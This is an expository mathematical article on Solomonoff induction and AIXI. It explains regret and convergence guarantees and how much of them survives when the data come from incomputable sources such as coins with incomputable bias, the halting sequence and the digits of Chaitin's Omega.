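# Universal induction in incomputable worlds and in worlds that contain the predictor

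## What do Solomonoff prediction and AIXI guarantee in a computable world?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 and Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970. It considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, gives more weight to those with short programs, and updates the weights as data arrive. No computer can do this exactly. If a computable law, deterministic or random, produces the data, the forecasts approach the true probabilities, and their total error stays below a bound that depends on the length of the shortest program for that law. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends the theory to actions and rewards. It is an idealised agent that plans its actions to maximise expected reward under a Solomonoff-style mixture of possible environments.

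The theorems assume that the world follows a law that the hypotheses can express. This assumption can fail if the world follows no computable law, or if it contains the predictor and what happens next depends on forecasts that none of the hypotheses can reproduce. Even in a computable world, the theory gives two guarantees that rest on different assumptions, so how much of it still holds in these other worlds depends on which guarantee one means.

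### Forecasts and log loss

A predictor receives a sequence of bits, one at a time. After each finite string $x$, it assigns probabilities to the next bit being 0 or 1, and then the bit appears. The process that generates the bits is called the source, and it may involve chance. Hutter (2005) points out in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* that time series and classification problems both fit this setting.

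The score is log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. If the predictor gives each bit a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit whichever occurs. If it gave the bit that occurred a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.15 bits. At one in a thousand the loss is about 10 bits, and at zero it is infinite.

A measure $\mu$ assigns each finite binary string $x$ a probability $\mu(x)$ that the sequence begins with $x$. The empty string has probability 1, and the probabilities of a string's two one-bit extensions sum to its own: $\mu(x0)+\mu(x1)=\mu(x)$. For example, the uniform measure gives each string of length $n$ the probability $2^{-n}$. The probability that the next bit after $x$ is 1 is $\mu(1\mid x)=\mu(x1)/\mu(x)$, so a measure can serve as a hypothesis about the source or as a predictor. When someone predicts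 with $\mu$, the probabilities given to the successive bits of $x$ multiply to $\mu(x)$ and their logarithms add, so the total log loss on $x$ is $-\log_2\mu(x)$.

The regret of a predictor $\rho$ against a rival $\mu$ on a sequence $x$ is the total log loss of $\rho$ minus that of $\mu$, which equals $\log_2\big(\mu(x)/\rho(x)\big)$. It is negative when $\rho$ predicts the sequence better than $\mu$.

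### Three levels of computability

The probabilities in question are real numbers, and a program can get hold of a real number in stronger and weaker ways.

- A quantity is **computable** if some program, given any desired precision, halts with an answer that close to the true value.
- It is **lower semicomputable** if some program produces a rising series of estimates that converges to it, without ever revealing how close the latest estimate is. The probability that a randomly chosen program halts is like this. One can run all programs side by side and add each one's share when it stops, but a further rise is always possible.
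- It is **limit-computable** if some program's estimates converge to it, possibly from both sides and at no known rate. Here the current estimate does not even supply a lower bound.

No computable predictor is universal in the sense of doing about as well as every computable measure. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces the reason to an argument that Hilary Putnam made in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Given any computable predictor, one can build an infinite sequence by computing its forecast at each step and choosing a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. A program can generate this sequence, so some computable measure predicts it perfectly, while the original predictor has a log loss of at least one bit at every step.

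Solomonoff and Levin avoid this problem by enlarging the set of hypotheses to all lower semicomputable semimeasures, one of which can be used in place of all the others. A semimeasure is like a measure, except that some probability may be lost at each step, so $\nu(x0)+\nu(x1)\le\nu(x)$. Levin showed that a program can list every lower semicomputable semimeasure, which no program can do for the computable measures.

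### The universal predictor

There are two ways to build the universal predictor, $M$. One starts from a universal monotone machine $U$, a computer that reads a stream of input bits and writes a stream of output bits, and can never take back what it has written. Feed it fair coin flips. $M(x)$ is the probability that the output starts with $x$:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$, and the star allows any further output after $x$. The sum counts only minimal programs, those that the machine has just finished reading when it writes the last bit of $x$. Otherwise it would count both a program and its extensions. Every minimal program that reproduces the history $x$ adds to the sum, and each extra bit of length halves its contribution.

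The other construction is a weighted mixture of hypotheses:

$$M(x)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

The sum runs over all lower semicomputable semimeasures $\nu$, and the description length $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$. For a given machine, the two formulas agree only up to a constant factor, which does not affect what follows. Sterkenburg explains that varying the universal machine in the first formula gives exactly the same family of predictors as varying the computable weights in the second.

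$M$ belongs to its own set of hypotheses because we can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-\ell(p)}$ whenever a program $p$ finishes printing $x$. But $M$ is only a semimeasure, because some programs print $x$ and then either halt or run forever without printing anything more. Their weight counts towards $M(x)$ but not towards $M(x0)$ or $M(x1)$, so $M(x0)+M(x1)$ is strictly less than $M(x)$.

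Solomonoff repaired this by rescaling at every step. The normalised universal predictor, $M_{\text{norm}}$, gives the empty string probability 1 and then forecasts

$$M_{\text{norm}}(b\mid x)=\frac{M(xb)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}$$

for each bit $b$. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that $M(x)=0.10$, $M(x0)=0.06$ and $M(x1)=0.02$. Then $M$ forecasts 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.2, and a fifth of the probability has vanished. The normalised forecasts are 0.75 and 0.25, in the same ratio of three to one.

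At each step, rescaling divides by a smaller number than $M$ does, so $M_{\text{norm}}(x)\ge M(x)$ for every string. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, conclude that $M_{\text{norm}}$ predicts just as well as $M$ in the standard theory. However, $M_{\text{norm}}$ is limit-computable but, unlike $M$, not lower semicomputable. The choice between the two seldom matters, but Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, found that it does when only some of the bits follow a rule.

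### Bounded regret on every sequence

Take the mixture formula and throw away every term except the one for a particular hypothesis $\mu$. The discarded terms cannot be negative, so

$$M(x)\ \ge\ 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)\qquad\text{for every string }x,$$

up to a constant factor that depends on how one builds $M$. This property is dominance: $M$ gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that $\mu$ gives it, and the fraction does not shrink as the string grows. Nearly everything in the theory follows from this one line.

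The set of lower semicomputable semimeasures is a good class to use because one of its members dominates the whole set. Hutter (2005) considered the alternatives and found that no computable semimeasure dominates all computable measures, and no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures. So moving up to the limit-computable level does not give a stronger predictor that also dominates its own class.

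Taking logarithms in the dominance inequality gives the first guarantee. On every finite sequence, the regret of $M$ against $\mu$ satisfies

$$\log_2\frac{\mu(x)}{M(x)}\ \le\ K(\mu)+\text{constant}.$$

On every individual sequence, $M$'s total loss exceeds $\mu$'s by at most about $K(\mu)$ bits. This bound assumes nothing about the source of the bits, which may be a computable law, an incomputable one, or an adversary who picks each bit after seeing the forecast.

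Suppose the hypothesis that a coin lands 1 a quarter of the time needs a 20-bit program. Someone who knows the coin's bias still loses about 0.81 bits per toss on average, or roughly 811,000 bits over a million tosses. Ignoring constants, $M$ loses at most 20 bits more than that person, whether over the first million tosses or the first billion, so its average extra loss per toss goes to zero.

If the 20-bit hypothesis is a deterministic law and the sequence obeys it, the law has no loss, so the total loss of $M$ is at most 20 bits. Each time $M$ gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, it loses at least one bit, so this can happen at most 20 times. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a related bound on the shortfall $1-M(\text{correct bit})$. Summed over all time, it is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$, which is about 14 here.

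For hypotheses that involve chance, low regret tells us less about the individual forecasts. Regret is a running total in which gains offset losses. Hutter gives a small example with a predictor that mixes just two hypotheses in equal parts, one coin that lands 1 a quarter of the time and another that lands 1 three quarters of the time. Suppose the sequence is 010101 and so on. After each complete pair of bits, the two coins have given the string equal probability, and so has the mixture, which means that its regret against either coin is exactly zero. Between pairs it never exceeds about 0.6 bits. Yet the mixture's forecast for a 1 keeps jumping between 1/2 and 3/8, and never settles on the 1/4 or 3/4 of either coin. ($M$ itself would quickly catch on to the alternation, which has a very short program.)

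The constant $K(\mu)$ also depends on the choice of universal machine. Changing the machine alters all description lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, but nothing limits how large that number may be. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which restates the bound in terms of program length, notes that a sufficiently poor choice of machine makes the error bound arbitrarily large. A figure such as "twenty bits" therefore describes a law relative to a particular machine. The main content of the result is that, for a fixed machine, the bound stays constant as the data grow, but a badly chosen machine could make the bound too large to be useful over a short run of data.

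Sterkenburg also questions a popular reading of the theory as a vindication of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. The proof requires each hypothesis to have some positive weight, but the weights need not fall with program length. Weights such as $1/(i(i+1))$ for the $i$-th hypothesis on a list would also give dominance. Favouring short programs makes the constant small for laws that are short on the chosen machine. Sterkenburg argues, rightly it seems, that the guarantee comes from dominance and that it is unclear what simplicity adds.

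### Convergence when the source is one of the hypotheses

The second guarantee is Solomonoff's convergence theorem, and it does make an assumption about the source. Suppose that the bits really come from a computable measure $\mu$. Then, with probability one, the forecasts of $M$ approach the true probabilities, and the expected squared errors have a finite sum:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}_\mu\Big[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\ \le\ \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)+\text{constant}.$$

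Here $x_{<t}$ is the string of bits before step $t$, and $\mathbf{E}_\mu$ is the average over sequences that $\mu$ generates.

The proof has four steps. It uses natural logarithms, which is where the factor $\ln 2$ comes from.

1. At each step, measure the gap between the two forecasts by the relative entropy
$$d_t=\sum_{b}\mu(b\mid x_{<t})\,\ln\frac{\mu(b\mid x_{<t})}{M(b\mid x_{<t})}.$$
This is the extra log loss that $M$ should expect on the next bit if $\mu$ really generates it. It is never negative, because no forecast has a lower expected log loss than the true probabilities.
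2. Add up the expected gaps over the first $n$ steps. The logarithms of the one-step ratios combine into the logarithm of a single ratio for the whole string, so the sum equals the expected regret, $\mathbf{E}_\mu[\ln(\mu(x_{1:n})/M(x_{1:n}))]$.
3. By dominance, that regret is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ on every sequence, constants aside, so its average is too.
4. For binary forecasts, $d_t$ is at least twice the squared difference between $M(1\mid x_{<t})$ and $\mu(1\mid x_{<t})$. Dividing by two gives the theorem. Missing probability does no harm in this step, since it only adds to the loss of $M$.

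Convergence with probability one follows because a sum of squares with a finite expected value is itself finite with probability one, so its terms must go to zero.

The proof uses dominance only at step 3. It uses the assumption about the source at steps 1 and 2, where the average over the next bit uses the same $\mu$ that appears inside the logarithm. On an arbitrary sequence, the one-step differences in loss can have either sign, so gains can offset losses. When $\mu$ is the source, the expected differences are all zero or positive, so a bounded total forces the individual gaps to shrink. Hutter's alternating sequence does not contradict this, because each of the two coins would produce it with probability zero.

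For a 20-bit law, the total expected squared error is at most $20\times 0.693/2$, or about 7. Each forecast that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total squared error, so the expected number of such forecasts is at most about 700 over an infinite future. Each forecast that is off by 0.5 or more adds at least 0.25, so the expected number of those is at most 28.

The theorem does not determine when these errors occur. Their finite total does not imply that individual errors shrink faster than $1/t$, where $t$ is the length of the data, because the errors need not fall steadily. Hutter showed this in 2005 with a series that equals $1/\sqrt{t}$ when $t$ is a perfect cube and zero otherwise. Its sum is finite, yet at step one million the term is 0.001, a thousand times larger than $1/t$. Solomonoff (2008) nevertheless inferred the faster rate from the finite total in *Three Kinds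 of Probabilistic Induction*. Convergence can defensibly be called "fast" only in the sense that the number of bad forecasts is limited. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) uses the term this way, with a slightly different measure of error.

The forecast can overestimate the probability of a rare event by a large factor. The difference between the forecast and the true probability goes to zero for both possible next bits, but their ratio is guaranteed to approach one only for the bit that occurs. Hutter mixes a source that produces a 1 at step $t$ with probability $\tfrac12 t^{-3}$ and a rival hypothesis that assigns it probability $\tfrac12 t^{-2}$. With probability about 0.45, the source never produces a 1. On that run of zeros, the rival keeps at least a fixed positive share of the weight, so the mixture's probability for a 1 falls only as fast as the rival's.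 The mixture's probability and the true probability both go to zero, but the mixture overestimates the chance of a 1 by a factor that grows without limit.

The number of errors in guessing the next bit is also bounded. Leike and Hutter cite an earlier result of Hutter's that if a predictor that knows $\mu$ makes $E$ errors, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most $E$ plus a term of order $\sqrt{E}$ in expectation. Solomonoff's predictor still makes errors on a source that is unpredictable even when $\mu$ is known, but the extra errors from having to learn $\mu$ become small relative to $E$ as $E$ grows.

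### AIXI

A predictor only watches. AIXI acts, and the world responds. In each cycle $k$ the agent chooses an action $a_k$ and receives a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines the simplest version, for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ cycles, in one line:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

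The formula is easier to read from the right. The last sum applies Solomonoff's idea to environments. It includes every program $q$ that would turn the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ into the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$, and weights each by its length. The bracket is the total reward from now until the end. The alternating maxima and sums represent the agent's planning. At each future cycle up to $m$, the agent takes the best action available, then averages over the percepts that might follow. The $\arg\max$ gives the current action, which is the first step of the best plan.

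As with $M$, an equivalent construction mixes hypotheses, which here are the lower semicomputable environments. Each environment takes a sequence of actions as given and assigns probabilities to percepts, and a percept cannot depend on later actions. An environment assigns no probabilities to the actions, so it is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts, as Leike and Hutter (2015) stress in *On the Computability of AIXI*.

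Dominance carries over separately for each sequence of actions, and so do the guarantees about prediction. If the true environment is in the set, AIXI's forecasts of its percepts converge along the history that its own actions produce. This holds however hard those actions are to compute, because the mixture never has to predict them.

The guarantees about reward are weaker. Hutter reports that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. He also reports that a variant eventually collects as much reward as an agent that knows the environment, in settings where this is possible. But AIXI can predict the results of its own actions well while being wrong about the actions it avoids. If the initial weights make a lever look dangerous, AIXI may never pull it and so gather no evidence that it is harmless. In their paper on knowledge-seeking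 agents, Leike and Hutter attribute AIXI's failure to achieve asymptotic optimality to this lack of exploration. Its performance need not approach the best possible even in the long run.

AIXI is not among its own hypotheses. As defined, it is not even limit-computable in general. Leike and Hutter showed this, correcting Hutter's 2012 account, which describes AIXI's actions as limit-computable. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and no converging approximation can reliably detect the tie. With a suitable definition of value, an agent that only has to come within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best value is limit-computable. Limit-computability is still weaker than the computability AIXI's environments must have, and the forecasts of $M$ are likewise harder to compute than the hypotheses behind them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures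 in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that a process outside AIXI's set of hypotheses generates the full history of actions and percepts. The theorems about percepts still hold as long as the actions count as inputs from outside the world.

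## Why does the convergence proof fail for an incomputable source, and how much is lost?

Suppose that the bits follow a law $\mu$ that no program can compute. Even a biased coin can follow such a law, because there are only countably many programs and so almost every probability of landing 1 is incomputable. Solomonoff's convergence theorem does not cover these sources, and Lattimore and colleagues state that Solomonoff induction guarantees nothing when $\mu$ is not computable. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, maintains that the universal predictor $M$ performs well even then. The two claims are compatible because the theorem needs a computable source but most of its proof does not. How much of the result still holds depends on the source.

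### The step that fails

Only the third of the proof's four steps uses the computability of $\mu$. That step relies on dominance, which is guaranteed when $\mu$ is one of the hypotheses in the mixture. The mixture contains no incomputable measures, so this guarantee is lost when $\mu$ is incomputable.

The convergence proof fails because $M$ mixes only lower semicomputable semimeasures, and no incomputable measure $\mu$ is lower semicomputable. If a program could approximate $\mu(x)$ from below for every string $x$, it could also approximate it from above by subtracting from 1 its estimates for all the other strings of the same length, which would make $\mu$ computable. An incomputable $\mu$ therefore has infinite description length and zero weight in $M$. Adding incomputable measures to the mixture would not solve the problem, because there are uncountably many of them and only countably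 many measures can have positive weight.

The other steps still work. The expected one-step gaps add up to the expected regret whether or not anyone can compute $\mu$, and the last step is an inequality between pairs of probabilities. As Hutter notes, these parts of the argument hold for any two measures. Putting them together gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{E}_\mu\Big[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\ \le\ \tfrac12\ln 2\cdot G_n,\qquad G_n=\mathbf{E}_\mu\Big[\log_2\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{M(x_{1:n})}\Big].$$

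$G_n$ is the expected gap, in bits, between $M$'s total log loss and the loss of someone who knows $\mu$. For a computable source it never exceeds $K(\mu)$ plus a constant. For an incomputable source it may keep growing, and how fast it grows determines how much of the theorem still holds.

### How fast the gap grows

In the mildest case, the gap never exceeds some fixed number of bits, and the convergence theorem still holds with that number in place of $K(\mu)$. This can happen even when the source is incomputable. Suppose a source chooses once, with an incomputable probability $q$, between two computable laws of 20 bits each, and follows the chosen law from then on. No program can compute the source's probabilities, because they depend on $q$. But $M$ assigns every string at least $2^{-20}$ times the probability that each law assigns it, and therefore at least $2^{-20}$ times any weighted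 average of the two. The source's probability is such an average, so the gap is at most 20 bits, ignoring constants.

Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures*, studied what happens when the gap can grow. They let the fraction in the dominance inequality shrink as the string gets longer:

$$M(x_{1:n})\ \ge\ c_n\,\mu(x_{1:n}).$$

The gap is then at most $\log_2(1/c_n)$. The expected excess loss per bit is $G_n/n$, so it goes to zero if $\log_2(1/c_n)$ grows more slowly than $n$. If $c_n$ shrinks no faster than a power of $1/n$, the gap grows at most in proportion to $\log n$. A stronger result then holds, namely that $M$'s expected excess loss at each step, averaged over the steps so far, goes to zero with probability one.

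The average gap per step can go to zero while individual forecasts keep failing. Ryabko and Hutter show that this can happen however slowly the total gap grows. For example, a predictor on a sequence of 1s might forecast 1 with certainty except at steps 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where it gives 1 a probability of one half. Each lapse adds one bit to the gap, so the predictor loses only five bits in the first million steps. The next lapse comes after more than four billion steps, but the lapses never stop. $M$ quickly learns a sequence of 1s, but a slowly growing gap does not rule out the same pattern on a harder source.

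If the gap grows in proportion to $n$, $M$ loses, on average, a fixed amount more per bit than a better-informed predictor. The gap cannot grow faster than that, because $M$'s total loss never exceeds $n$ plus a constant. This bound holds because $M$ dominates the uniform measure, which loses exactly $n$ bits on every sequence of length $n$. The bound is useless as a guarantee, since a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 to the next bit also satisfies it.

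For many incomputable sources, it is easy to show that the gap grows slowly. Hutter points out that if some computable predictor $\rho$ has a gap that grows more slowly than $n$ on such a source, then so does $M$, because $M$ loses at most about $K(\rho)$ bits more than $\rho$.

### A coin with an incomputable bias

One such source is a coin that lands 1 with an incomputable probability close to 0.3. Someone who knows this probability loses about 0.881 bits per toss on average, or about 881,000 bits over a million tosses.

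A simple program can do almost as well without knowing the bias. After seeing $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, it forecasts a 1 with probability

$$\frac{b+\frac12}{a+b+1}.$$

After three zeros and a one, for example, the forecast is 1.5/5, or 0.3. This is the add-one-half rule, or Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *Context Tree Switching*, restate a known bound on its regret: on every sequence of $n$ bits, the rule loses at most $\tfrac12\log_2 n+1$ bits more than any predictor with a fixed bias. For a million tosses that is about 11 bits. The rule is computable, so $M$ dominates it, and $M$'s gap is at most those 11 bits plus a constant, roughly the length of a program for the rule. Leaving out the constant, the expected squared errors of $M$'s forecasts add up to less than 4 over the million tosses.

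$M$ succeeds on coins with an incomputable bias because it dominates every coin with a rational bias, and rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to the true bias. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives this explanation. The half in $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ reflects a trade-off between the bits needed to specify an approximate bias and the bits lost by predicting with it. Specifying a bias to within 0.001 takes about 10 bits. Near 0.3, an error of that size loses about 0.0000034 bits per toss, or 3.4 bits over a million tosses. The loss per toss is proportional to the square of the error, so one more binary digit becomes worthwhile each time the number of tosses quadruples.

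For all but countably many biases the gap does grow without limit. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2020) gives an argument that applies to predictors in general. For each bias $p$, consider the set of infinite sequences in which the fraction of 1s tends to $p$. These sets do not overlap, so no predictor can give positive probability to more than countably many of them. For any other bias, the source gives probability one to the long-run fraction of 1s being exactly $p$, while the predictor gives this event probability zero after any number of tosses. Even so, $M$ can forecast the next toss very well.

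For the next toss, the logarithmic gap guarantees that the average excess goes to zero with probability one. It is harder to determine whether each individual forecast converges. In 2006 Ryabko and Hutter conjectured that it does for every coin, but they had only a sketch of a proof.

### Which programs halt

The next source involves no chance. All programs are numbered, and bit $i$ is 1 if program $i$ eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly decide whether every program halts. The source's true measure gives this sequence probability one and has no loss, so the gap is $M$'s total loss. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* excludes sequences like this one from the start because no algorithm can learn to predict them. But $M$ is not an algorithm, and its loss on this sequence is tiny.

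Suppose someone wants to know which of the first million programs halt, and knows only how many do. They can run all million programs side by side and count the ones that stop. When the count reaches the known number, every program still running will run forever, so they can write down all the answers. Barzdins' lemma is based on this procedure and applies to any set whose members a program can list. *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets* bounds the shortest description of the first $n$ answers at $\log_2 n$ bits plus a constant if $n$ is known, and $2\log_2 n$ bits plus a constant if it is not.

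The programs that make up $M$ are not given $n$, and each must mark where its own description ends. By a bound that Hutter quotes, specifying the number one million in this way takes about 29 bits. The count $h$ takes another 20. A program of about 49 bits, plus a fixed number for the instructions, therefore prints the first million answers, so $M$'s total loss on them is at most 49 bits plus a constant. Rounding $n$ up to a power of two, here $2^{20}$, lowers the bound to about 30 bits plus a constant, because the exponent takes only about 9 bits to specify and $M$ also includes programs that print more than the required string.

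If we ignore the constant, $M$ therefore gives the correct answer a probability of one half or less at most about 30 times in the first million steps. $M$'s total loss stays bounded only on computable sequences, so here it grows without limit, but no faster than about $\log_2 n$.

The trick works because the definition of $M$ doesn't limit how long a program may run. The program that counts to $h$ finishes, but no computable function of $n$ gives an upper bound on its running time. *On Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (2008) uses another part of Barzdins' result to show how much a time limit can lengthen descriptions. For some sets whose members a program can list, the first $n$ yes-or-no answers about membership have a description of length logarithmic in $n$, but under any computable time limit the shortest description grows in proportion to $n$.

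A computable predictor with a low total loss would provide a compressed version of the sequence that a program could unpack within a computable time. On these sequences, therefore, every computable predictor loses at least some fixed fraction of a bit per step, while $M$'s average loss goes to zero. This shows that Hutter's condition, that some computable predictor does well, is sufficient but not necessary for $M$ to do well.

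### The digits of Chaitin's halting probability

Gregory Chaitin's number $\Omega$ is the probability that a computer halts when its program comes from fair coin flips. The computer must use self-delimiting programs, so that no valid program is the beginning of another. Then

$$\Omega=\sum_{p\ \text{halts}}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

$\Omega$ is lower semicomputable, but its binary digits are random in a strict sense. *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (2017) describes this kind of randomness in terms of betting: no effective strategy can win an unlimited amount on the digits at fair odds. Effective strategies here include those whose winnings a program can approximate from below.

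This determines how well $M$ can predict the digits of $\Omega$. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and, at each step, divides all their money between 0 and 1 in proportion to $M$'s forecasts. At fair odds, the gambler has at least $2^n M(x)$ dollars after a string $x$ of length $n$. On the digits of $\Omega$, $2^n M(x)$ must stay below some fixed limit, so $M(x)$ is at most a constant times $2^{-n}$, and $M$'s total loss is at least $n$ bits minus a constant. Over a million digits, $M$ loses a million bits, give or take a constant, so up to that constant it does no better than a forecaster who always gives 0 and 1 equal probability.

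A predictor with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program halts, would lose nothing. Ord and Kieu, in *Representations of Omega in Number Theory*, describe a program that lists ever better approximations to $\Omega$ and stops if one of them exceeds a chosen fraction. The program halts exactly when $\Omega$ is above that fraction, so the predictor can use the oracle to compare $\Omega$ with any fraction. Comparing it with 1/2 gives the first binary digit, comparing it with 1/4 or 3/4 gives the second, and so on.

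$M$ does much better on the halting answers than on $\Omega$, though both record which programs halt, because $\Omega$ records this far more densely. *Notes on random reals* (2012) proves that the first $n$ digits of $\Omega$ are enough to compute which programs of up to $n$ bits halt. Given the first 19 digits, for example, we can run all programs and add up $2^{-\ell(p)}$ for those that halt until the sum reaches the value of those digits. If a program of 19 bits or fewer halted after that, it would add at least $2^{-19}$ and push the sum above $\Omega$, which is impossible. There are about a million strings of up to 19 bits, so 19 digits of $\Omega$ settle about a million halting questions. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) notes that the halting answers contain infinitely much information in total, but the first $n$ of them hold at most about $\log_2 n$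 bits of it.

The table compares these sources with a fair coin, over a million bits.

| Source | Computable? | Loss of a predictor that knows the source | $M$'s extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | Yes | 1,000,000 bits | At most a constant |
| Coin with an incomputable bias near 0.3 | No | About 881,000 bits | At most 11 bits plus a constant |
| Which programs halt | No | 0 | At most about 30 bits plus a constant |
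| Digits of $\Omega$ | No | 0 | 1,000,000 bits, give or take a constant |

Being incomputable is therefore different from being unpredictable. The fair coin is a computable source that nobody can predict, whereas $M$ predicts almost all of the halting answers even though no program can compute them. $M$ has practically the same loss on the fair coin and on $\Omega$, but knowing the source removes the whole loss on $\Omega$ and doesn't help with the coin. The last row counts against $M$ only if it is fair to compare $M$ with a predictor that has a halting oracle, rather than only with computable ones. Sterkenburg observes that nobody can rule out in advance that the world will produce an incomputable sequence on which the universal mixture fails.

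### The weights when no hypothesis is true

Bayes' rule works the same way whether or not any hypothesis is true. After a string $x$, the share of the weight that belongs to hypothesis $\nu$ is

$$\frac{2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)}{M(x)}=\frac{2^{-(K(\nu)+L_\nu(x))}}{M(x)},$$

where $L_\nu(x)$ is the total log loss of $\nu$ on $x$. The exponent has a concrete meaning. A standard method called arithmetic coding, which Veness and colleagues describe, turns forecasts with a total loss of $L$ bits into a compressed file of fewer than $L+2$ bits. So $K(\nu)+L_\nu(x)$ is roughly the length of a two-part description of the data: a program for the hypothesis, followed by the data compressed with its help. The hypothesis with the most weight is the one that has given the shortest description so far.

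If no hypothesis is true, the one with the most weight can keep changing. Consider two hypotheses about the coin with a bias near 0.3, one wrong by 0.001 and the other by 0.0001. The second takes about 3.3 more bits to specify, but its accuracy makes up for this after about a million tosses. After a hundred million, the first is more than 300 bits behind, so its weight is negligible. A still more accurate hypothesis later overtakes the second in the same way. Since the true bias is incomputable, every fixed bias in the mixture eventually loses nearly all its weight. $M$ also includes the add-one-half rule, which does keep up, but that rule describes a way of learning about coins rather than a particular coin.

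On the halting answers, every hypothesis that predicts one definite sequence is eventually wrong. A program that contains the number of halting programs among the first million is right about all of those but lacks the information to continue, so programs that contain larger counts replace it. On the digits of $\Omega$, by contrast, no hypothesis ever beats the uniform measure by more than a constant number of bits. The fair-coin hypothesis therefore keeps at least a fixed share of the weight forever, even though the digits are not produced by chance.

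A lasting share of the weight is therefore not evidence that a hypothesis is true. For example, $M$ is a member of its own mixture, and setting $\nu=M$ in the formula gives it a weight of $2^{-K(M)}$ after any data.

The weights also depend only on past loss, which can be a poor guide to the accuracy of the next forecast. Ryabko and Hutter construct an example in which a predictor mixes two hypotheses with equal initial weight, and the data are all 1s. The first hypothesis gives a 1 at step $n$ probability $n/(n+1)$, so its forecasts converge to the truth. The second gives a 1 probability 1 except at steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where it gives a 1 probability $1/\sqrt{n}$. Just before step 65,536, the first hypothesis has a total loss of 16 bits and the second only 7, so the second has 512 times as much weight. The second then gives the next 1 a probability of 1/256, so after 65,535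 ones in a row, the mixture gives another 1 a probability of about 0.6%.

The same thing happens at every later step in the series, and the forecasts get worse each time. The mixture's forecasts therefore do not converge, although those of its first hypothesis do. The mixture's total loss is still low. Even after the bad forecast at step 65,536, it is 15.4 bits, less than the first hypothesis's 16 bits.

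## Is it enough to predict as well as every computable predictor?

The regret bound holds on every sequence, including those produced by incomputable worlds. The main defence of Solomonoff induction in such worlds relies on this. It treats the hypotheses in $M$ as methods of prediction, rather than as candidate descriptions of the world, one of which must be true. No hypothesis in $M$ then has to be true, because $M$ only has to predict about as well as the best of these methods.

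### Hypotheses as rivals

Solomonoff induction gives incomputable laws zero weight, and critics object that nobody can be so sure that the world is computable. Defenders on the online forum LessWrong have replied that the relevant limit is on what a human forecaster can compute, not on the world. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a program can carry out any procedure that a person could follow mechanically. Any systematic forecasting method a person could use is then among the computable predictors that $M$ is compared with, and $M$ loses at most a constant number of bits more than that method, even in an incomputable world.

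In the discussion below Wei Dai's *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012), a commenter applies this idea to aliens who offer a device that may be a halting oracle. We give the device some programs, record its answers, and then run the programs. A sensible strategy is to predict that the programs it labels non-halting will keep running, give the others a small chance of halting at each step, and keep some weight on a fallback in case the aliens are lying. Because the device's answers are part of the data, a program can follow this strategy, so the strategy is one of the computable predictors $M$ is compared with.

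Suppose the strategy needs a 200-bit program and saves an average of one bit per tested program compared with any strategy that ignores the device. After 1,000 tests, $M$ is at least 800 bits ahead of those strategies, ignoring constants. None of $M$'s hypotheses can compute the device's answers in general, but $M$ can still use the answers once they appear.

Sterkenburg distinguishes reliable predictors, whose forecasts converge to the true probabilities, from optimal predictors, which do as well as every other possible predictor. $M$ is reliable for computable sources, but calling it universally reliable means assuming that the world contains no other kind, which Sterkenburg considers hard to evaluate. Calling it universally optimal means assuming instead that every possible predictor is computable. That is easier to defend because, as the statistician Schervish joked in 1985, nature does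 not seem to share the computational limits of statisticians.

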